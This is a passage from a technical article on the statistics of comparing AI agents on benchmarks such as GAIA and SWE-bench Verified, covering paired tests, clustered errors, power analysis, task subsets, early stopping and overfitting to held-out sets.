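McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one of the two agents solved, because tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to decide which agent is better. If the agents had equal chances of success on every task, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The exact version of the test calculates the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in either direction. Researchers conventionally call the difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

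Fu and colleagues published a table of this kind for two multi-agent workflows, Jarvis and ChatEval, on 163 GAIA questions.

| | ChatEval succeeded | ChatEval failed |
|---|---|---|
| Jarvis succeeded | 44 | 33 |
| Jarvis failed | 18 | 68 |

The workflows differed on 51 questions, and Jarvis won 33 of them. The sign test treats each of these questions as a fair coin toss, and gives a probability of 0.049 for a split at least as uneven as 33 to 18. The two workflows' grades have a correlation of 0.37, and the paired standard error is 4.3 points on a difference of 9.2, which gives a p-value of 0.033 if we assume a normal distribution (a bell curve). Wang shows that the paired standard error, the sign test and the bootstrap (which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the tasks) agree closely when agents differ on many tasks. With 51 such tasks, the gap between 0.033 and 0.049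 is mostly due to the normal approximation.

If two agents differ on only five tasks and the same agent does better on all five, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063. A result therefore can't be significant at the 5% level unless the agents differ on at least six tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports a 4-task difference between two scaffold settings. That difference would have a p-value of 0.125 even if the same setting did better on every task where the two differed.

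### A nine-point gap on GAIA

In their main GAIA experiment, Fu and colleagues ran Jarvis and a single agent once each, with the same model and tools. Jarvis answered 77 of 165 questions correctly (46.67%) and the single agent answered 62 (37.58%), a difference of 9.09 percentage points.

The standard errors of the two scores are 3.88 and 3.77 points, so the unpaired standard error of the difference is √(3.88² + 3.77²) = 5.41 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. The interval for this difference runs from −1.5 to +19.7 points. Because it includes zero, we can't conclude from the published totals alone that Jarvis is better.

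Both systems attempted the same questions, so a paired analysis would be more appropriate. Fu and colleagues published no table of paired results for these two systems. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on the missing numbers when the totals are fixed at 77 and 62.

| Solved only by Jarvis | Solved only by the single agent | Correlation | 95% interval for the gain | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
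| 48 | 33 | 0.00 | −1.5 to +19.7 points | 0.12 |
| 33 | 18 | 0.38 | +0.7 to +17.5 points | 0.049 |
| 28 | 13 | 0.50 | +1.6 to +16.6 points | 0.028 |

Wang's rule of thumb amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5, which would give a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. The measured correlation between Jarvis and ChatEval is lower, and a similar value here would make the result borderline. Based on the two totals alone, the agents could have differed on anywhere from 15 to 139 questions, so the exact p-value could be anything from below 0.0001 to more than 0.2.

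The correlation between two agents' results can't be calculated from their percentage scores alone, so developers need to publish the result of every task for every attempt. For 165 questions, that is a list of 165 zeros and ones per attempt. With these lists, anyone can run a paired test against any other agent that attempted the same tasks, including agents built later.

Even in the most favorable row of the table, the size of the gain is very uncertain. The interval runs from +1.6 to +16.6 points, so the improvement could be too small for most users to notice or large enough to change which product they buy.

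### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that tasks are drawn independently. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several issues from one software repository. An agent that handles a repository's code well tends to do well on all the issues from that repository, so we learn less from 40 issues in one repository than from 40 issues in 40 repositories.

Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them:

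SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of [ sum of (d − average d) over the tasks in the group ]² )

When the tasks in a group are unrelated, their positive and negative deviations tend to cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary paired one. If the deviations all have the same sign, each group counts as roughly one observation. Miller calculated the clustered standard error of one model's score on two question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.62, compared with 0.86.

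Tasks in the same group are less strongly correlated on SWE-bench Verified, but the groups are large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analyzed 129 public submissions and found that differences between the 12 repositories typically account for 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. Grouping multiplies the variance of a score by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is that share. If the 500 tasks were spread equally over the 12 repositories, the standard error would be about 50% larger than without grouping. The repositories actually have unequal numbers of tasks, which increases the standard error further.

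This correction applies only to a claim about other repositories. Someone who wants to know how an agent performs on further issues from the same 12 repositories can treat them as fixed. The correction is also probably smaller for a difference between agents than for a score. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the repositories' share fell to 1.2%, and most of what cancels in a paired comparison is difficulty. But Qiu measured scores, and the share for differences could be higher if two scaffolds suit different kinds of code.

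Clustered methods need many groups, and 12 is few. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. The intervals contained the submission's score on all 500 tasks 91% of the time when the 40 tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other agents' published per-task results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly. These intervals contained the full score 94% or 95% of the time, even when all the tasks came from one repository.

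### Error bars that measure something else

Readers often judge a difference by the error bars next to each score, which can be misleading in several ways. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 frameworks with GPT-5.2 on three benchmarks and reports a mean accuracy and a "standard error of the mean" for each framework. OpenAI-Agents-Python has a mean of 75.94% and a standard error of 15.82, and LangGraph has 74.57% and 15.11. Anyone who takes these standard errors at face value will conclude that the experiment couldn't detect a difference of 20 points.

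Rasheed and colleagues calculate the figure by dividing the standard deviation of a framework's three benchmark scores by √3. OpenAI's framework scored 91.06% on BBH, 44.31% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 92.45% on the science benchmark ARC. These scores have a standard deviation of 27.4, which gives 15.8. They state that the figure describes variation between benchmarks, but its name suggests uncertainty about the mean. For most of the frameworks, it mainly reflects a GSM8K score about 45 points lower than the other two. TaskWeaver, which failed at almost everything, has one of the smallest values, 3.12.

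The three benchmarks have more than 16,000 tasks. If the claim is about tasks like these, the standard error of the mean for OpenAI's framework is about 0.3 points, roughly a fiftieth of the published figure. If the claim is about other benchmarks, the three scores are the right data, but we should pair them by benchmark. OpenAI's framework led LangGraph by 1.26 points on BBH and 2.89 on ARC, and trailed by 0.04 on GSM8K. The mean difference is 1.37 points, with a standard error of 0.85. With only three benchmarks, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant, so this isn't evidence that the lead would hold on others.

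A standard error doesn't reveal a fault that affects every framework equally. The GSM8K scores of about 44% are suspiciously low for GPT-5.2, since Fu and colleagues' single agent scored 94% on 400 questions from that benchmark with the older GPT-4.1. A problem with the prompts, token limit or answer extraction seems more likely than weak arithmetic.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their correctly calculated 95% intervals overlap. On GAIA, the interval for Jarvis runs from 39.1% to 54.3%, and the interval for the single agent from 30.2% to 45.0%. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that the difference isn't significant, but the intervals could overlap even if it were. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart, whereas an unpaired test needs a difference of only 2.77 standard errors for significance, and a paired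 test with a correlation of 0.5 needs 1.96. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference.

It is also a mistake to check only whether one agent's score lies outside the other's interval, as the single agent's 37.6% lies outside Jarvis's. This check ignores the error in the 37.6%. If two equally good agents were tested on separate samples of tasks, it would wrongly show a difference about one time in six. Publishing an interval for the difference itself solves both problems.

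### Small benchmarks and the normal approximation

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Researchers disagree about how many results are enough. Wang treats the approximation as adequate above about 100 tasks, and Miller recommends it for any benchmark with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

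In simulated benchmarks with known true success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks. With 30 or fewer tasks, they contained it even less often, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Intervals based on clustered standard errors had the same problem on small samples.

The approximation is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If an agent fails every task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width. AutoGen, one of the workflows that Fu and colleagues tested, solved 3 of the 26 questions in Level 3, the hardest level of GAIA. The usual formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 23.8%, while the Wilson interval runs from 4.0% to 29.0%. The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error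 calculated at that rate instead of at the observed score.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of the distribution obtained by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updating on the observed successes and failures. Both intervals performed well at every sample size the researchers simulated. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe but tends to be wider than necessary.

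They are right about small benchmarks, and the better methods take only a line or two of code. The choice of method matters less in a comparison like the one between Jarvis and the single agent, with 165 questions and scores near 50%. An interval that covers 92.5% instead of 95% is about a tenth too narrow, while a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0 between the two agents' scores changes the width by almost a third.

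A team can also check its whole procedure by comparing an agent with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Two independent sets of answers from an unchanged model should show no difference. If the procedure finds significant differences in much more than 5% of such comparisons, its standard errors are too small.

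### Many comparisons at once

A p-value threshold of 0.05 allows one false alarm in twenty tests of equally good agents. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests, reaching about 26% with six independent tests. This matters for the Jarvis result because Fu and colleagues compared six multi-agent workflows with the single agent on GAIA, and Jarvis had the largest lead.

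Holm's method corrects for running many tests at once. The analyst sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. That test and all later ones count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant.

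With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value for Jarvis was 0.028. Multiplying it by six, to correct for testing six workflows, gives 0.17. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't make the result significant either, because the other five workflows finished within three questions of the single agent and their p-values can't be lower than 0.25. Jarvis's lead would stay significant after correction only if it and the single agent differed on 29 questions or fewer, which requires a correlation of about 0.65. The correction is necessary for someone who picked Jarvis after seeing the table, but not for someone who had decided before the experiment to test only Jarvis.

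The set must include every comparison the analyst made, even those that were not published. On a leaderboard, that means every pair. In *evalci*, a paper about a software library for these tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks were not significant. The smallest, 0.8 points between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is about 2.2 standard errors and would have been significant in a single unpaired test. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests because the results for individual questions were not public. Paired tests might have separated more of the models.

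The same correction changes how to read the ranking of the 22 frameworks. Thirteen of them have means between 74.57% and 75.94%, which makes 78 pairs to compare. The 1.37-point gap between the top and bottom of this group is about 3.2 unpaired standard errors over tasks like these, with a p-value of about 0.001. Multiplying by 78 raises this to about 0.11, so the totals don't show that any of the thirteen is better than another. A paired test could still find a difference, and Rasheed and colleagues have released the per-task logs required to run one.

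## How many tasks and runs are needed, and which tasks to use

A difference that fails a significance test may still be real, because the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Before running any agents, researchers can use a power analysis to calculate how many runs or tasks they need to reach a chosen power. Detecting gains of two or three points takes far more than the single run that most papers report.

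### Power from its inputs

The calculation links four quantities: the true difference δ between the agents, the standard error of the measured difference, the significance level and the power. Any three determine the fourth.

At the usual 5% level, a measured difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. A normally distributed measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. To reach 80% power, the conventional target, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

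δ = 2.80 × SE

As with significance tests, the right standard error depends on whether the claim covers only the benchmark's tasks or others like them.

### Runs on a fixed set of tasks

Suppose each agent runs the whole benchmark R times, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/R). Putting this into the formula and solving for R gives

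R = 2 × (2.80 × σ / δ)²

With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, R is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment on SWE-bench Verified:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
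| 1 point | 8 runs per agent | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The formula treats σ as known. If researchers estimate it from the same runs, nine runs give about 76% power to detect a 2-point difference, and they need ten to reach 80%. The loss of power is greatest for the smallest entries in the table. With σ = 1.5, two runs per agent would detect a 5-point difference less than half the time, because two runs give a very imprecise estimate of σ. A team that can do only a few runs should take σ from earlier experiments or calculate it from the success rates on each task.

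With one run per agent and σ = 1.5, a real 2-point gain has only a 16% chance of being significant. The measured difference must exceed 4.2 points to pass the test, so a team that finds a significant gain will report at least twice the true one.

Repeated runs are expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) quotes a cost of $760 for one run of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified with OpenHands, an open-source coding scaffold. At that price, comparing two agents costs about $13,700 with nine runs each and about $54,700 with 36 runs each.

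Even 36 runs show only which agent is better on these 500 tasks, because σ doesn't measure how the agents would do on other tasks.

### Tasks for a claim about other tasks

For the wider claim, the calculation starts from the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree, meaning that exactly one of them succeeds. If each agent attempts each of n tasks once and they disagree on a share q of them, the paired standard error is approximately √(q/n). The number of tasks needed is then

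n = 7.85 × q / δ²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared. With q = 20%, GAIA's 165 public questions can detect a difference of about 10 points with 80% power. Detecting 3 points takes about 1,740 tasks, more than three times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

| Share of tasks on which the agents disagree | Detectable with 100 tasks | With 165 tasks | With 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
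| 10% | 8.9 points | 6.9 | 4.0 | 870 |
| 20% | 12.5 points | 9.8 | 5.6 | 1,740 |
| 30% | 15.3 points | 11.9 | 6.9 | 2,620 |

A disagreement rate of 20% is a realistic assumption. Jarvis and ChatEval, the two multi-agent workflows compared earlier, disagreed on 31% of their GAIA questions. Even two runs of the same agent differ on a share of tasks equal to twice the average of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, that share is between 15% and 20%.

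Jarvis led a single agent by nine points. If the two disagreed on 31% of questions, an experiment with 165 questions would detect a real nine-point difference only 57% of the time. Benchmarks with groups of related tasks need even more tasks.

### When extra runs stop helping

In Miller's sample-size formula, each agent makes K attempts at each task, and a and b are again the two agents' success rates on a task:

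n = 7.85 × [ Var(a − b) + (average of a(1 − a) + average of b(1 − b)) / K ] / δ²

Extra attempts are worth making while the part divided by K is large compared with Var(a − b). Once that part is small, only adding tasks helps.

Miller works through an example in which both agents' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 across tasks. Var(a − b) is then 1/12, and the two averages add up to 1/3. (Miller uses 1/9 instead of 1/12, which is an arithmetic slip, so the figures here differ slightly from the published ones.) With 198 tasks, the smallest difference that the experiment can detect with 80% power changes as follows:

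| Attempts per task by each agent | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 |

The first three extra attempts lower the figure by almost 5 points, and all the attempts after the tenth lower it by about 1 point in total. For the score of one agent under the same assumptions, Miller finds that two attempts per task cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

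If new tasks are available and cost the same as repeats, adding tasks is better than repeating them for a claim about tasks in general. In the example, with 1,000 attempts per agent, the smallest detectable difference is 5.7 points for 1,000 tasks attempted once, 7.7 for 200 tasks attempted five times, and 9.6 for 100 tasks attempted ten times.

New tasks are often not available, though. On GAIA's 165 public questions, two agents like those in the example would have to differ by at least 6.3 points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably, no matter how many times they repeated each question. A claim of a 3-point gain on tasks like GAIA's would need a larger benchmark to support it.

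Repeating tasks helps much more when the two agents are nearly the same. In Wang's comparison of two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from chance in the attempts was six times that from the tasks. This makes the variance 36 times as large, so it would take 36 attempts per task to make the two equal. A developer who has changed one line of a prompt is probably closer to this case than to Miller's, and can learn a lot from repeating the same tasks.

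Miller advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for detecting a 3-point difference. With its error corrected, the calculation gives 727 questions, but it assumes that the answers contain no randomness. Agents as noisy as those in the example would need about 3,630 tasks with one attempt per task, or about 1,020 with ten attempts per task.

### What researchers run instead

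Because of the cost, researchers often run agents on only part of a benchmark. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold in which a coordinating model creates helper agents as needed. The tests covered all 165 GAIA questions, but only 100 randomly chosen issues from SWE-bench Verified and 70 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

With Gemini 3 Flash, their scaffold solved 82 of the 100 issues and ReAct solved 64, a gap large enough to detect with a sample of this size. With Claude Haiku 4.5, their scaffold solved 70 and OpenHands solved 68, which is no evidence of a difference.

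Ruan and colleagues used an even smaller sample to test one of their main design ideas, that the coordinator should choose what each helper sees. On 50 GAIA questions, each attempted once, they report an average of 96% when the coordinator chose the context and 86% when helpers got none. (Their scores for the three difficulty levels work out to 92% and 84% overall.) The difference is four or five questions, too few to be statistically significant even if choosing the context did better on every question where the two results differed. The idea may well be right, but this test is too small to show it.

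Other papers use a selection of GAIA. *MCP-Flow* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to choose an agent's first tool call. Its GAIA scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 103, the size of a text-only selection that many papers on web search use. The method raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 55.34% to 57.28%, or from 57 questions to 59. Neither that gain nor GPT-4o's gain of five questions can be significant in a paired test. Only Qwen3-4B's gain, from 11 questions to 22, was large enough that it could be.

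*MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025), a master's thesis on choosing a model for each role in a team of agents, is an extreme case. Each of 30 teams attempted ten GAIA questions, five easy and five medium, so one question is worth 10 percentage points. The teams averaged about 24%, and the best three scored 50%. If every team had a 24% chance on every question, we would expect about two of the 30 to score 50% or more by luck.

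Sabbatella also reports that one mixed team matched the score of a team using DeepSeek-V3 throughout, at 65.8% lower cost. The mixed team clearly cost less on those ten questions, but the matching scores don't establish that the two teams perform equally well, because a score of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

### Why scores on different subsets are not comparable

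Suppose an agent solves 300 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. If we keep those results and score them on random samples of 100 issues, 95% of the samples will give scores between about 51% and 69%. The difference between two such samples has a standard deviation of about 6 points, even though the agent and its attempts are the same. If two papers each use their own random sample of 100 issues, their comparison includes this noise as well as the random variation between attempts.

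They also lose the benefit of pairing. When both agents score near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs 2.5 times as many tasks per agent as a paired one in which one agent succeeds and the other fails on 20% of tasks.

Deliberately selecting tasks can shift the score in a predictable direction. In the repeated GAIA runs by Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-5's scores on the three levels average 55.2% over all 165 questions. With Sabbatella's mix, half from Level 1 and half from Level 2, they average 58.3%. This 3-point gain comes entirely from leaving out the hard questions. Using text-only questions similarly removes the need to read images or spreadsheets.

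A fixed, published subset avoids these problems, because everyone runs the same tasks and can compare results task by task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for example, uses a fixed set of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. But a set this small can detect only large differences, of about 18 points or more when two systems disagree on 20% of tasks.

### Choosing tasks by past difficulty

Tasks that every agent solves or every agent fails can't distinguish between agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) therefore proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This is based on item response theory, the statistics behind school and aptitude tests, in which the information a task gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and is highest when p is one half.

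Ndzomga tested the rule on past results from eight benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In each test, Ndzomga hid some agents, chose tasks using the others, and then checked how well those tasks reproduced the hidden agents' full results. The hidden agents were either a single agent, all those using one scaffold, or those that joined the leaderboard later.

On seven of the benchmarks, the rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. The table compares the remaining tasks with random subsets of about the same size. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and equals 1 if they are identical.

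| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, difficulty filter | Random subsets, average | Random subsets, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixed 50) | 50 | 21 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| CoreBench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.543 |

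On the first three benchmarks, the filter is barely better than an average random subset, and it helps mostly by avoiding unlucky draws. (The "worst" column shows the lowest of many draws, while the filter's figure is an average, so the two aren't directly comparable.) On the last two, it is clearly better than an average random subset.

Predicting the agents' actual scores worked less well. Ndzomga measured this with R², the share of the variation in full scores that the subset predicts. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but 0.65 when he held out a whole scaffold. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. A new scaffold changes which tasks are easy for an agent, which changes the relationship between the subset score and the full score, but the order of the agents can stay the same. Ndzomga therefore recommends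 publishing the subset's rankings, not its raw scores.

The rule requires full results from five to ten agents and a benchmark with enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65, and the rank correlation there was 0.736. The selected tasks also go out of date when agents improve sharply, because tasks of medium difficulty become easy for all of them.

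### Stopping attempts early

Shi and colleagues save money within each task. In their example, an agent had to fix a function that returned file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. It reproduced the bug by step 20 and made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23. It then worked on tests for another 22 steps. An observer who knew the right answer could have stopped the attempt at step 23 and recorded a success.

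EarlyEval automates this judgement. After every step, it runs two small statistical models on the trajectory, one to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed and the other to estimate the probability that it will fail. The models use signs such as repeated edits, error messages and the time since the last test, along with the reference solution if the benchmark provides one. If either probability passes a threshold, EarlyEval stops the attempt and records the predicted result. Shi and colleagues trained the models on more than 21,000 past trajectories, excluding those of the agent under test.

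With a threshold of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of attempts and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. It saved 26% of the steps and changed an agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points. On Terminal-Bench, it saved 25% of the steps for agents with an unfamiliar model and 18% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, with an error of about 2 points in both cases.

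The saving helps little when comparing two agents with similar scores. If cost is proportional to steps, a 26% saving allows 35% more attempts on the same budget. Even if every extra attempt were on a new task, the smallest detectable difference would fall by only 14%, such as from 5.6 points to 4.8. An average error of 1.1 points in each score could cancel that improvement.

### Preserving a ranking and separating two close agents

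Both methods reproduce whole leaderboards well. EarlyEval's rankings correlated with the full results at between 0.959 and 0.994. But a rank correlation depends mostly on pairs of agents that are far apart in score, which almost any reasonable test would rank correctly.

A very high rank correlation with the original leaderboard doesn't show that a method can tell neighbouring agents apart, and most claims of a small gain concern neighbours. For example, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on in a leaderboard of 30 agents puts 15 of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the wrong order, about as many as tossing a coin for each pair would. The Spearman rank correlation with the original leaderboard is still 0.993.

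When comparing two particular agents, the number of their disagreements that the subset keeps matters more, because McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails. Suppose two agents disagree on 33 of GAIA's 165 questions, and 28 of those 33 are among the 82 that the difficulty filter keeps. If each agent solves the same share of the 28 as of the 33, the difference between them, measured in standard errors, shrinks by only about 8%, while the cost halves. Using the money saved to run each of the 82 questions a second time would probably more than make up for the loss.

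Filtering is a bad choice if the new agent's advantage lies in solving tasks that almost all earlier agents failed, because the filter removes those tasks. It can also make the same gain look about twice as large as on the full benchmark, since a lead of eight questions is 4.8 percentage points out of 165 questions but 9.8 out of 82.

Early stopping has a different weakness because its errors can favour one scaffold. In one test on Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered Claude Code's score by 1.2 points and OpenHands's by 4.6, changing the gap between them by 3.4 points. EarlyEval predicted only failures in this test, so every mistake lowered an agent's score. A scaffold that recovers well from apparent dead ends would probably lose the most, and running more attempts wouldn't correct the bias. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for repeated tests during development, and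 full runs for any score that others will cite.

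## Held-out tasks and gains that come from tuning to the test

If developers tune an agent on the same tasks they test it on, its score will be too high, even on a complete run of hundreds of tasks. Only new tasks can show how much of a gain comes from tuning, because repeated attempts reuse the tasks the agent was tuned on.

### Development, validation and test tasks

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their tasks into three sets. Developers can use the development set however they like, including reading the answers and copying examples into the prompt. They use the validation set to choose between variants of the agent. The test set, or held-out split, supplies the published score and must not affect any decision about the agent. *VeRO* (2026), a system in which agents improve other agents, divides one of its benchmarks into 59 development tasks, 60 validation tasks and 486 test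 tasks. The small development and validation sets limit the computation needed for repeated runs, while the large test set makes the final score fairly precise.

Keeping the test set separate is harder for an agent than for a model because developers tune so many parts of an agent: the prompts, tool descriptions, stored memories, step limit and stopping rule. Someone who raises the step limit after seeing test attempts run out of steps has tuned the agent to the test set, even if the prompt never changes.

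This can happen without anyone noticing. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers business questions from data, using a hand-written list of synonyms to interpret them. Before the final test, the developers found five phrases in the list that appeared nowhere in the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous questions in the test set. They deleted the phrases, but noted that seeing the test questions might also have influenced other choices, such as which features to build. They therefore call their result "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure".

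### The best of ten equally good variants

Choosing between variants raises the reported score even if nobody reads a single test question. Suppose a developer tries k variants that are all equally good, runs each one once and reports the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the highest exceeds the true level by c × σ on average, where

c = ∫ z × k φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

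Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The integral averages z over every case in which one variant scores z standard deviations above the true level and the other k − 1 score less. For ten variants, c is 1.54. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of a single run on SWE-bench Verified, the reported score is on average 2.3 points too high.

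| Equally good variants | c | Average inflation with σ = 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

If the team runs the baseline only once and picks the highest-scoring of ten variants that are really no better than the baseline, it will report a gain of about 2.3 points. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for picking the best of ten.

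Running the winner again on the same tasks removes this inflation, since the 1.5 points measure only the variation between runs. But the winner may also happen to suit these particular tasks, and a rerun doesn't correct for that, so the relevant standard deviation for a claim about other tasks is larger. If any two variants disagree on 20% of GAIA's 165 public questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 points. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.5 points for each variant, and the best of ten will score about 3.8 points too high.

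In practice, some variants are better than others. If their true levels also vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of ten single-run scores will be about 3.3 points above the average, and half of that lead will be luck. Picking the variant with the highest score is still the right decision, but the developer needs to measure it again on tasks that played no part in the choice.

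### How different the held-out tasks should be

How much the test tasks should differ from the development tasks depends on how general the developers claim their agent is. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguished four levels of generality and checked whether each of 17 agent benchmarks held out the right kind of task for its level.

| Level | Example of what the agent should do | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
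|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Solve US grade-school mathematics problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Book a flight, even after the website changes | The same task under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Do anything on the web | Different tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Browse the web and also control robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

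Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit for a stated plan to add a suitable held-out set. Seven had no held-out tasks and no stated plan to add any. The count involves some guesswork, because many papers didn't make clear how general an agent the benchmark was meant to measure.

Their main example was WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. At the time, an agent called STeP led the leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several Reddit tasks require opening a user's profile, and STeP did this by adding "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This procedure would fail if the site changed its address format, and it doesn't help on a different site.

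STeP's developers aimed to build agents for a known set of tasks, so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But the 35.8% is misleading if read as a measure of how well the agent would use the web in general, and WebArena had no unfamiliar websites to test that. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to be drastically less accurate on such sites. That seems very likely given how STeP works, but they didn't test it.

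"AI Agents That Matter" argues that overfitting to a benchmark is a worse problem for agents than the presence of test questions in a model's training data, because a developer can write knowledge of the test directly into the scaffold. If the benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, the scaffold could even include a table of answers. The paper also holds benchmark developers responsible for preventing this overfitting, because designing one benchmark without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent.

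### GAIA's public questions as a test set

Most papers on GAIA report their main result on the 165 public questions (the validation set) instead of the 300 with hidden answers. *AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a shared store of lessons from past tasks, gives the usual reasons.

Tang and colleagues' agent attempts a question, two helper agents look up relevant lessons and comment on the attempt, and the agent tries again. The lessons used for GAIA come from about 7,500 tasks in four other datasets, not from GAIA itself. They say they tested on the public set because earlier papers used it, which makes the results comparable. They also say some versions of their method need to know whether the first attempt was right, which is impossible when the answers are secret.

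The table shows their results with GPT-4.1.

| Setting | Without Agent KB | With Agent KB | Uses the right answers to guide the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final answer per question | 55.15% | 61.21% | No |
| Second attempt only at failed questions | 61.82% (pass@2) | 67.27% | Yes |
| Best of three attempts, with further refinements | 68.48% (pass@3) | 73.94% | Yes |

Only the versions in the last two rows need the right answers. The version in the first row never learns whether its attempt was right, so it could have run on the hidden questions. The other two rely on answers that no user can supply, because a user who already knew them wouldn't need the agent. Their scores measure what the method could do with a perfect checker.

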